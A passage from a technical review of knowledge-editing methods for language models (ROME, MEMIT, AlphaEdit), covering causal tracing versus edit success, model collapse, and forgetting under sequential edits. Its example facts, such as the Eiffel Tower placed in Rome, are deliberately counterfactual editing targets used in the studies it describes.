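The story about Lister is also made up. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model invents plausible details to fit the new fact. The penalty on the "is a" prompt doesn't always prevent essence drift. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one generated text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

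Another example compares an MLP edit with an edit at the late site. Meng and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning on the attention weights of layer 33 to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model generated the new location after the edit prompt, but still described the tower as a symbol of France when prompted about what it was. After a ROME edit, the model generated text describing the tower as the symbol of Rome and placing it across from St Peter's Basilica. This fits the idea that late attention only passes on a fact that earlier MLP layers have recalled. But the two edits used different procedures and weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the edit was made.

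Fifteen volunteers ranked texts about 50 edits, giving 150 judgements on consistency with the new fact and 150 on fluency. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text more consistent than text from constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it more fluent. One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. Given the start of a sentence about the language spoken in Tirana's twin city, the ROME model generated text about the Chinese and their economy. All three raters ranked this text as the most consistent and the text from constrained fine-tuning as the most fluent.

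If there were no ties, the ratios mean ROME won about 64% of the comparisons on consistency and 43% on fluency. With 150 judgements, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the advantage in consistency is fairly secure, but the loss in fluency could be chance.

### When a single edit breaks the model

For a few facts, one ROME edit leaves the model unable to write sensible text. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to a difference between the published formula and the released code. The formula uses the averaged key $k$ throughout. The code uses it in some places and, in others, the key $k^o$ from the prompt without a prefix:

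$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k^o}$$

This matrix still maps $k^o$ to $v$, so the edit works. But the denominator, which is always positive in the published formula, can be close to zero here if the two keys differ enough. In the worked example, if the key without a prefix were $(2, -0.9)$, the denominator would fall from 1.5 to 0.1, and the output for the key $(1,0)$ would move by $(5, 9.5)$ instead of $(2/3, 0)$.

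Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, explain which facts cause this collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of them have a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. These models have unusual internal states at the first token of any text, so the subject's key changes substantially when a prefix moves it to a later position. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator in ROME's update averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for normal ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,085.

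Llama 2 7B avoids the problem with such subjects because its tokenizer puts a special token before every text. It collapsed on only 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact records, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Yang and colleagues could not explain these collapses.

Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse, but the edit usually fails on these facts. In GPT-2 XL it succeeded in only 5% of the problem cases, because the test prompt has no prefix and so produces a key the edit did not target. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%, though the edit worked on only 17% of rewordings.

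The error hardly affects the published averages. On 5,000 GPT-2 XL records, Gupta and colleagues got an overall score of 89.35 with the original code and 89.18 with the corrected version. For GPT-J, the correction raised the score from 89.32 to 92.22. An average over thousands of separate edits can therefore be high even if a few of them ruin the model.

### Does a successful edit change knowledge?

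In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that MLP layers store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. They first applied Dai and colleagues' neuron search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Grammatical information was about as concentrated as factual information and was in the same upper layers.

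Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron follows how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar. Suppressing it switched the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in only 5.2% of cases at most. For facts, they cite success rates for neuron edits between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

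The low success rates seriously weaken the claim that a handful of neurons holds a fact. The grammar result is less damaging, because a memory could hold both facts and grammatical patterns, but it does mean that finding a few influential neurons is not evidence of anything specific to facts.

Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits extend to statements that should change along with the edited one. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits succeeded at least 96% of the time, but scores for synonyms and reversed statements were much lower.

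The Rome example is a weak test, because the edit did not move Rome out of Italy and "Italy" is arguably still a correct answer. Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a reversed statement needs its own edit. The synonym failure is harder to dismiss, though it is understandable given how ROME works. ROME ties the new value to the key that one name produces. A different name for the same thing produces a different key, and unless the two keys are close, the layer returns nearly its old value.

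ROME searches for any output of the chosen layer that makes the model answer "Paris", without first looking for the old fact. That output only has to outweigh what the other layers contribute in favour of "Seattle". This matters for the localised-fact hypothesis because an edit could succeed in a layer that had little to do with the original fact.

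## Whether tracing tells an editor which layer to change

Even if a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact, tracing could help an editor choose which layer to change, provided edits work better where traces are stronger. They do on average over many facts, but for an individual fact, the strength of the trace at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work.

### A match between averages

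Meng and colleagues ran ROME on GPT-2 XL with each combination of the layer to edit and the token supplying the subject's key. Edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, the scores for rewordings and for similar subjects were both highest in the middle layers, and the rewording score peaked at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens carried over poorly to rewordings, damaged similar subjects, or did both. The averaged traces peak close by, around layers 15 to 17. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that they had understood both where and how the model stores facts.

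However, two averages can peak at the same layer even if the trace is useless for any particular fact. Suppose there are three facts and three layers to choose from:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Tracing effect, fact C | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Average tracing effect | 23% | 40% | 23% |
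| Edit score, same for all three facts | 70% | 95% | 70% |

Both averages peak at layer 18. But an editor who edited fact A at layer 10, where its trace peaks, would score 25 points lower than one who ignored the trace and edited every fact at layer 18. Researchers have to compare traces and edits for each fact separately to find out whether real facts behave like this.

### The comparison fact by fact

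*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with editing success in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit successfully in layers 4 to 9, but many of these facts had their strongest tracing effects elsewhere, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. They recorded the strongest effect at any token for each layer, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. Then they used ROME to edit the fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time, and calculated a rewrite score for each edit:

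$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{\mathbb{P}'[o^*] - \mathbb{P}[o^*]}{1 - \mathbb{P}[o^*]}$$

Here $\mathbb{P}[o^*]$ is the probability of the false object before the edit and $\mathbb{P}'[o^*]$ is its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means the false object now has all the probability, and 0 means the edit did not change its probability.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. Trace strength accounted for under 2% of the variation in edit scores at layer 6, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

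Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from all layers and used linear regression to predict their rewrite scores. They judged each regression by its $R^2$, the share of the variance in the scores that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is an edit's actual score, $\hat y$ the predicted score and $\bar y$ the average of all the scores. One regression used only the choice of layer, which amounts to predicting that every edit will get the average score for its layer. It explained 94.7% of the variance. A regression on the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The combined regression, in which the tracing effect could matter more at some layers than at others, explained 94.8%.

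The last layer, layer 28, must account for nearly all of the variance that the choice of layer explains, so the 94.7% is not evidence that the choice among the other layers is very important. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, where the prediction errors in the paper's appendix imply that edits failed almost completely. Those edits failed because ROME changes the output at the last subject token, and after the final layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

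A fairer test of tracing is how much it explains of the variance that the layer doesn't. The layer leaves 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and adding tracing to the regression explains 0.1 percentage points of that, which is still only about a fiftieth.

### Whether there was anything to predict

A defender of tracing could reply that no measure would have predicted much here. If nearly every edit scores above 96%, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Hase and colleagues tuned the editors to keep average rewrite scores at or below 99%, but this left only a narrow range of scores.

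The reply is a good one for ROME's rewrite score, but it works less well for rewordings, where scores varied much more between edits. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variance, which left plenty for the tracing effect to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 30.3%, so it explained about 3% of the remainder. Hase and colleagues also averaged the scores for the edit itself, for rewordings and for similar subjects. At most layers this average tended to fall slightly as the tracing effect rose, so even the small gain isn't a reason to edit where the effect is strong.

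For similar subjects, the layer alone explained only 1.1% of the variance in ROME's neighbourhood score, and the two predictors together explained only 1.5%.

Another possible objection is that a fact may be spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer would change part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. Layer choice explained 92.7% of the variance in rewrite scores for these facts, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

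They reached the same conclusion in GPT-2 XL and on the zsRE questions, where the tracing effect alone explained 4.2% of the variance and the layer explained 79.5%. It did not help to restore ten layers at once, to count only the effect at the last subject token, or to replace tracing with a test that set MLP outputs to zero in a clean run and measured the damage. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual setting, although both models are small by current standards and the facts are all short English statements.

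### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing also differs from editing in that it restores the true object after noise has hidden the subject, while editing inserts a false object with the subject visible. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing. Their example uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for which the true object is Spain.

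| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Largest gain from adding the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" probable | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
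| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable although noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The ranges cover four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. MEMIT and the five-layer fine-tuning both changed five layers per edit, so their edits could cover exactly the layers restored in the trace. Matching the layers in this way made no clear difference.

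For ROME and MEMIT, the tracing effect did not improve the prediction of how well erasure worked. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because knowing where a fact is ought to help in deleting it.

Fact forcing showed the clearest positive relationship. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer left 36.6% of the variance unexplained, and the trace explained 3.2 points of that, or about 9%. Hase and colleagues attribute this relationship to the noisy input. The choice of target can't explain it, since other tasks with different targets gave similar, weaker results, and neither can the difference between raising and lowering a probability. But few people need a model to answer "Spain" when noise has replaced the university's name. Even for this task, they found that using a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

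### How an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. These places can differ. If this is right, ROME's success at layer 18 doesn't confirm that the model stored facts there, although the traces could still be accurate. Hase and colleagues credit the traces with showing the importance of MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME also works best on average.

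They also suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. They supported it with Zhao and colleagues' work on reordering layers. Hase and colleagues cite the same study to show that arbitrary swaps do great harm, which would make it surprising if facts could enter at almost any layer. Both could be right if only swaps between distant layers do harm. In that case, the conjecture would be more plausible within a band of layers than across the whole model.

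### Pathways the model does not normally use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer a more detailed explanation. They studied a form of activation patching that copies only one direction of an internal vector. If $x$ is the vector from the Eiffel Tower prompt, $x'$ the one from the Colosseum prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

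$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (v^\top x' - v^\top x)\,v$$

If this changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", it is tempting to conclude that $v$ is where the model represents the city. An example with two numbers shows why that can be wrong. Suppose the first number differs between the two landmarks but has no influence on later layers. The second could push the answer towards "Rome", but it is zero for both landmarks, so the model doesn't use it to tell them apart:

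$$x = (-2,\,0), \qquad x' = (2,\,0), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1)$$

Copying all of $x'$ would leave the second number at zero and the answer at "Paris". Copying only along $v$ gives $(-2,0) + (2,2) = (0,2)$. The difference in the useless first number has now changed the second, which moves the answer towards "Rome" through a pathway that was dormant in both runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that such a patch need not be unusually large. Here it moves the vector by about 2.8, while copying all of $x'$ moves it by 4, so checking the size of the change would miss the problem.

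The activations in an MLP layer can change in many directions without affecting the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, each MLP layer reduces 6,400 activations to 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find single directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers that changed the model's answers about facts. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that had no influence on the layer's output. Copying the layer's entire activation also had a negligible effect on the score difference between the true and false objects, as in the example. They had found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences such as the one about Mary and John. One direction in an MLP layer cut the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas copying all of that layer's activations increased it by 8%. On this task, they found an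 even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a direction can evidently change the model's output even if the layer has learned nothing relevant.

This matters for editing because ROME's change to a layer also depends on a single direction of the activations. For edits from CounterFact, Makelov and colleagues constructed a one-direction intervention that approximated each ROME edit. They let the direction have any length and set the source activation to zero, unlike in an ordinary patch. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation closely matched ROME on every measure they used. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence the layer's output, all the approximation's rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They also showed that a one-direction patch can be turned into a rank-one edit with nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

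A ROME edit could therefore succeed in any MLP layer between the part of the model that supplies information about the subject and the part that uses it, even if that layer plays no role in recalling the fact. This would explain the high scores at nearly every layer in GPT-J. An editor is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway doesn't make the edits defective.

The explanation has gaps, however. The close match begins at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, just above the layer that Meng and colleagues edited, so the explanation is best supported in the layers where the traces are weaker. Makelov and colleagues compared the interventions only on the edit prompt and on the total change to the layer's output, without testing related facts. A seemingly dormant layer might also contain two real contributions that cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues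 consider this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights and partly because it would have to happen in a great many layers.

### Later comparisons in other models

Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words. They used MEMIT to edit four neighbouring layers at a time, always at the last subject token, and moved this window through the model. They ranked the windows by edit success and by average tracing effect. In LLaDA, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already fallen.

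Faulty tracing is an unlikely cause of the mismatch in Dream, because a gradient-based method and a test that set MLP outputs to zero both produced layer rankings that correlated with the tracing results at 0.98. But a ranking can exaggerate small differences when many windows work almost equally well, as they did in Dream.

The 0.98 for LLaDA doesn't contradict the finding for GPT-J either. Park and Jo compared averages, using different facts for tracing and editing, so their result is the same kind of evidence as Meng and colleagues' match around layer 18. This evidence suggests that average traces can sometimes help an editor choose a good range of layers, but it can't show that tracing an individual fact would improve on that range.

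The token with the strongest average tracing effect can also differ from the token where edits succeed most often. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the strongest tracing effect was at the first subject token, but Park and Jo found that edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% at the first.

Some recent work is more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. For text, layers 8, 10 and 12, chosen from the trace at the last subject word, did better than the layers chosen from the trace at the first subject word. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers in Gemma 3. Tracing raised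 the success rate from 94.77% to 95.22%, and the score on one of the stricter tests of generalisation from 70.90 to 75.01. These results suggest only that tracing is better than a poor default.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ran a stricter test. They edited each fact at every layer with the corrected version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

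| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 100% | 99.95% |
| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 93.0% | 85.4% |

The scores are for the edit prompt only. On CounterFact, choosing a layer for each fact could gain at most 1.3 points, so even a perfect guide would have helped little. There was more room for improvement on WikiBio, another editing benchmark, but layers chosen by tracing scored only 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma 3, well below the best fixed layer. The first column also overstates what any guide could achieve, since its scores use the best layer for each fact, chosen after seeing all the results.

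### Sweeping the layers on held-out facts

The practical alternative is to edit a set of facts at each candidate layer, starting from the original model every time, and compare the scores. These facts should not appear in the final test. The editor then tests the chosen layer on fresh facts. Averaged traces can narrow the search if they are already available, but a trace of one prompt is a poor guide, especially since its peak can move when the wording changes.

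Park and Jo followed this procedure with 500 CounterFact facts for each of their main models. They tried every window of four neighbouring layers, ranked the windows separately by efficacy and by success on rewordings, and chose the window with the best combined rank. They broke ties by efficacy. They left out the score for similar subjects because edits in the windows that did best on it tended to be too weak. An editor who cares about side effects could instead set a minimum for that score and choose among the windows that meet it.

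Including rewordings matters because success on the edit prompt often varies little between layers. In DiffuLLaMA, for example, success on the edit prompt ranged from 86% to 96% across five windows in the first twelve layers, while success on rewordings ranged from 42% to 67%.

The best layer to edit can also depend on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by having GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before the edit, then checking how much the edit lowered their probability under the model. Later layers generally did better on this measure, mostly the reverse of the pattern for their other scores. Including it in the average narrowed the differences between layers and moved the best results towards the middle of the model.

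A sweep needn't take longer than tracing. Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours on a single graphics processor to edit 652 facts at eight layers of GPT-J with one method, and about twelve to trace the same facts. For larger models, where repeated edits take more computation, Datta and colleagues propose estimating the best layer from gradients, without making any edits. They report that this gives better results than tracing and takes less computation. They also found that a layer chosen on one set of facts generally worked well on unseen ones, which makes a sweep worthwhile.

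Layers selected for one model don't transfer reliably to others, even closely related ones. In their sweeps, Park and Jo selected layers 1 to 4 for Llama 3 8B, 7 to 10 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4 to 7 for Dream, whose developers started from Qwen 2.5's weights. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose layers, found that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. It is therefore safer to repeat the sweep for each version of a model.

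## Editing many facts at once or in sequence

A ROME edit changes the layer's output for the edited key and for every other key that overlaps with it. A single edit's effect on those other keys is usually too small to matter, but over hundreds of edits the changes accumulate, and some undo earlier edits.

### Two overlapping keys

Suppose a layer takes a key of two numbers and returns 0 for every key. Fact A has the key (1, 0) and should return 10. Fact B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and should return −4. The overlap between the keys is their dot product, 0.6. This example leaves out ROME's matrix of key statistics to keep the arithmetic short.

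Editing A changes the weights from (0, 0) to (10, 0). The layer now returns 10 for A, but it also returns 6 for B. The edit for B therefore has to lower B's output by 10 instead of 4, which changes the weights to (4, −8). The layer then returns −4 for B as required, but its output for A has fallen from 10 to 4, so the second edit has partly undone the first.

The two facts are compatible, since the weights (10, −12.5) return 10 for A and −4 for B. An editor that has both facts can solve for these weights, while one that edits B without any record of A lacks the information to find them. However, the joint solution's larger weights disturb other keys more, moving the output for (0, 1) by 12.5 instead of 8.

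Real keys have thousands of entries and most pairs overlap less than this, but there are many more edits. If each of 1,000 edits moved an unrelated output by 1% of its size, the total shift would be about 32% of the original output if the directions were random, and ten times the original output if they were all the same.

### Writing a batch with MEMIT

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts into a model in one operation. They chose which layers to edit by tracing 501 facts in GPT-J and severing the MLP layers, as in the work on ROME. Severing had a large effect up to about layer 8 and little effect after that, so they edited MLP layers 3 through 8 instead of a single layer.

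For each fact $i$, MEMIT first looks for a target state $z_i$ at layer 8, the last layer in the range. Replacing $h_i$, the model's own vector at the last subject token, with $z_i$ makes the model give the new object. The search uses gradient descent and random prefixes, much like ROME's search for a value.

MEMIT then changes the weights so that the model produces $z_i$ by itself. It works upwards from layer 3 and asks each layer $l$ to supply part of the missing change:

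$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i}{8 - l + 1}$$

MEMIT makes a sixth of the change at layer 3, a fifth of what is still missing at layer 4, and so on until layer 8, which supplies the rest. It runs the model again after updating each layer, because the new weights alter what the later layers receive. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

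Within one layer, let the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$ be the old keys and their values, and those of $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimises the squared error on both sets:

$$\|\hat W K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

If the current matrix $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible, the solution is $\hat W = W + \Delta$, with

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

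$R$ is the change the layer still has to make for each new key, and $C_0$ stands for $K_0 K_0^\top$. As in ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from ordinary text, but they multiply the average of $kk^\top$ by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ preserves old associations better but stores new ones more weakly.

MEMIT does not enforce each edit exactly, as ROME does, so for a single fact the layer's output changes by only a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the requested amount, where $q = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$. This fraction is small when the key resembles those common in ordinary text and close to 1 when the key is distinctive.

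The term $K_1 K_1^\top$ accounts for interactions between the new facts. In the two-key example, if $C_0$ is 0.1 times the identity matrix, solving for both facts together gives 8.4 for A and −2.8 for B. Applying the same formula to A and then to B gives 3.9 and −3.1. The joint solution misses both targets slightly, but the sequential edits miss A's target by much more.

Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 CounterFact edits, after removing records that would have given the same subject and relation two different objects.

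| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

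ROME scored about 50 on all three tests, as would a model that chose between the true and false objects at random, so its scores don't mean that half of its edits survived. ROME did well with up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but left the model generating repetitive text.

However, the comparison between MEMIT and ROME varies both the method and how the edits were applied. MEMIT received all the facts at once, while ROME applied them one after another, so the table doesn't show how MEMIT would do on facts that arrive separately. With only a few edits, ROME's edits carried over to rewordings better than MEMIT's, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

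MEMIT also raised GPT-J's accuracy on 10,000 true facts from zsRE, from 26.4% to 96.7% on the edited questions and from 25.8% to 89.7% on rewordings. Every editing method had trouble with the relation between athletes and their sports. MEMIT could get these edits to carry over to rewordings only by making the model somewhat less accurate on similar subjects. When a batch mixed two relations, scores were close to the average of those from editing each relation separately.

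### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Because new facts usually arrive over time, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied single edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For ROME, they drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether the latest edit worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the model did on four standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

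With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the model lost a growing share of earlier edits, and its results on the language tasks declined. After between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the set, the model suddenly lost almost all earlier edits, failed the language tasks, and stopped responding properly to new edits.

Gupta and colleagues traced each breakdown to one "disabling edit". Applying the same edit to a fresh model ruined that model too. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. The study used ROME's released code, and the mismatched keys in that code probably explain these collapses in large part. They are less likely to explain the gradual decline, which began well before the collapse and also occurred with other editors.

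MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When Gupta and colleagues used it to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J one at a time, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits. Before that, MEMIT lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. GPT-J kept its ability on the language tasks for most of the sequence, but GPT-2 XL lost paraphrase detection long before its collapse. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such damage when it was made first, so the accumulated change to the weights caused the collapse here. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers eventually change so much that the unedited layers can no longer use their output.

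### Projecting the update away from old keys

AlphaEdit is designed to prevent this drift by allowing only weight changes that leave old outputs unchanged. In the two-key example, suppose A's output has to rise by 10 while B's stays the same. Changes along the direction (0.8, −0.6) don't affect B's output, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The change (10, −7.5) lies along this direction and raises A's output by 10. If the layer also had to preserve the output for a third key pointing in another direction, no free direction would remain, and the editor couldn't change A's output.

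Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, represent the old knowledge by a matrix $K_0$ of 100,000 keys from Wikipedia. They find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the old keys use it. With the unused directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection is

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top, \qquad \Delta P K_0 = 0$$

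Multiplying any update $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part that would affect the old keys. AlphaEdit then minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values and $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

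The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the formula. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so 100,000 varied keys will normally leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01, so old outputs can still change slightly. This cut-off also determines how many directions the editor can use. Earlier edits are less protected than the Wikipedia keys because the last term of the objective only penalises changes to those edits.

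The main test applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Neighbourhood before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
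| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

AlphaEdit's gain over MEMIT is largest in Llama 3, where MEMIT had nearly collapsed. Llama 3 also kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. But its neighbourhood score fell by almost 22 points, so protecting a sample of Wikipedia keys did not fully protect facts about the subjects most similar to the edited ones.

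### How long the projection lasts

The number of free directions is fixed before the first edit, and every new fact has to share them with the earlier ones. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested when this becomes a problem. It closely reproduced the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

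| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

By 5,000 edits, all four models were doing no better than a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have filled up, but they did not measure how much room was left.

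GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If its score of 97.8 covers all 10,000 edits, as the set-up implies, then at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have been correct again after the model had apparently lost them. An error in the run or the evaluation at 5,000 edits seems more plausible than such a large recovery, but Suresh and Hariharan leave both possibilities open. The decline in Llama 3 8B also appears on MMLU, a separate, broad test of knowledge, where the model's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end.

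AlphaEdit also worked in Qwen 2.5 3B, with 99.8% efficacy after 2,000 edits, but not in Gemma 2 2B (45.3%) or Phi-3 (48.9%). Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a weight change adds a predictable amount to it. The Phi-3 result is weaker evidence because the evaluation may have been faulty. Before any edits, Phi-3 already scored 46.4%, far above the other unedited models, and did little better than chance at telling true objects from false ones.

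### Making a sequence equal to a batch

Editing methods fail after fewer edits when the edits are applied in sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time to Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000. MEMIT still worked when it received all 10,000 facts as a batch, so the researchers looked for a sequential update that gives the same weights as the batch would.

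Their rule keeps a running matrix $A_j$, which combines the statistics of the old keys with those of the first $j$ edits. When fact $j+1$ arrives, with key $k$ and target value $v$, the editor adds the new key to the matrix and updates the weights. Written in terms of the target value, the rule is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_j k)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

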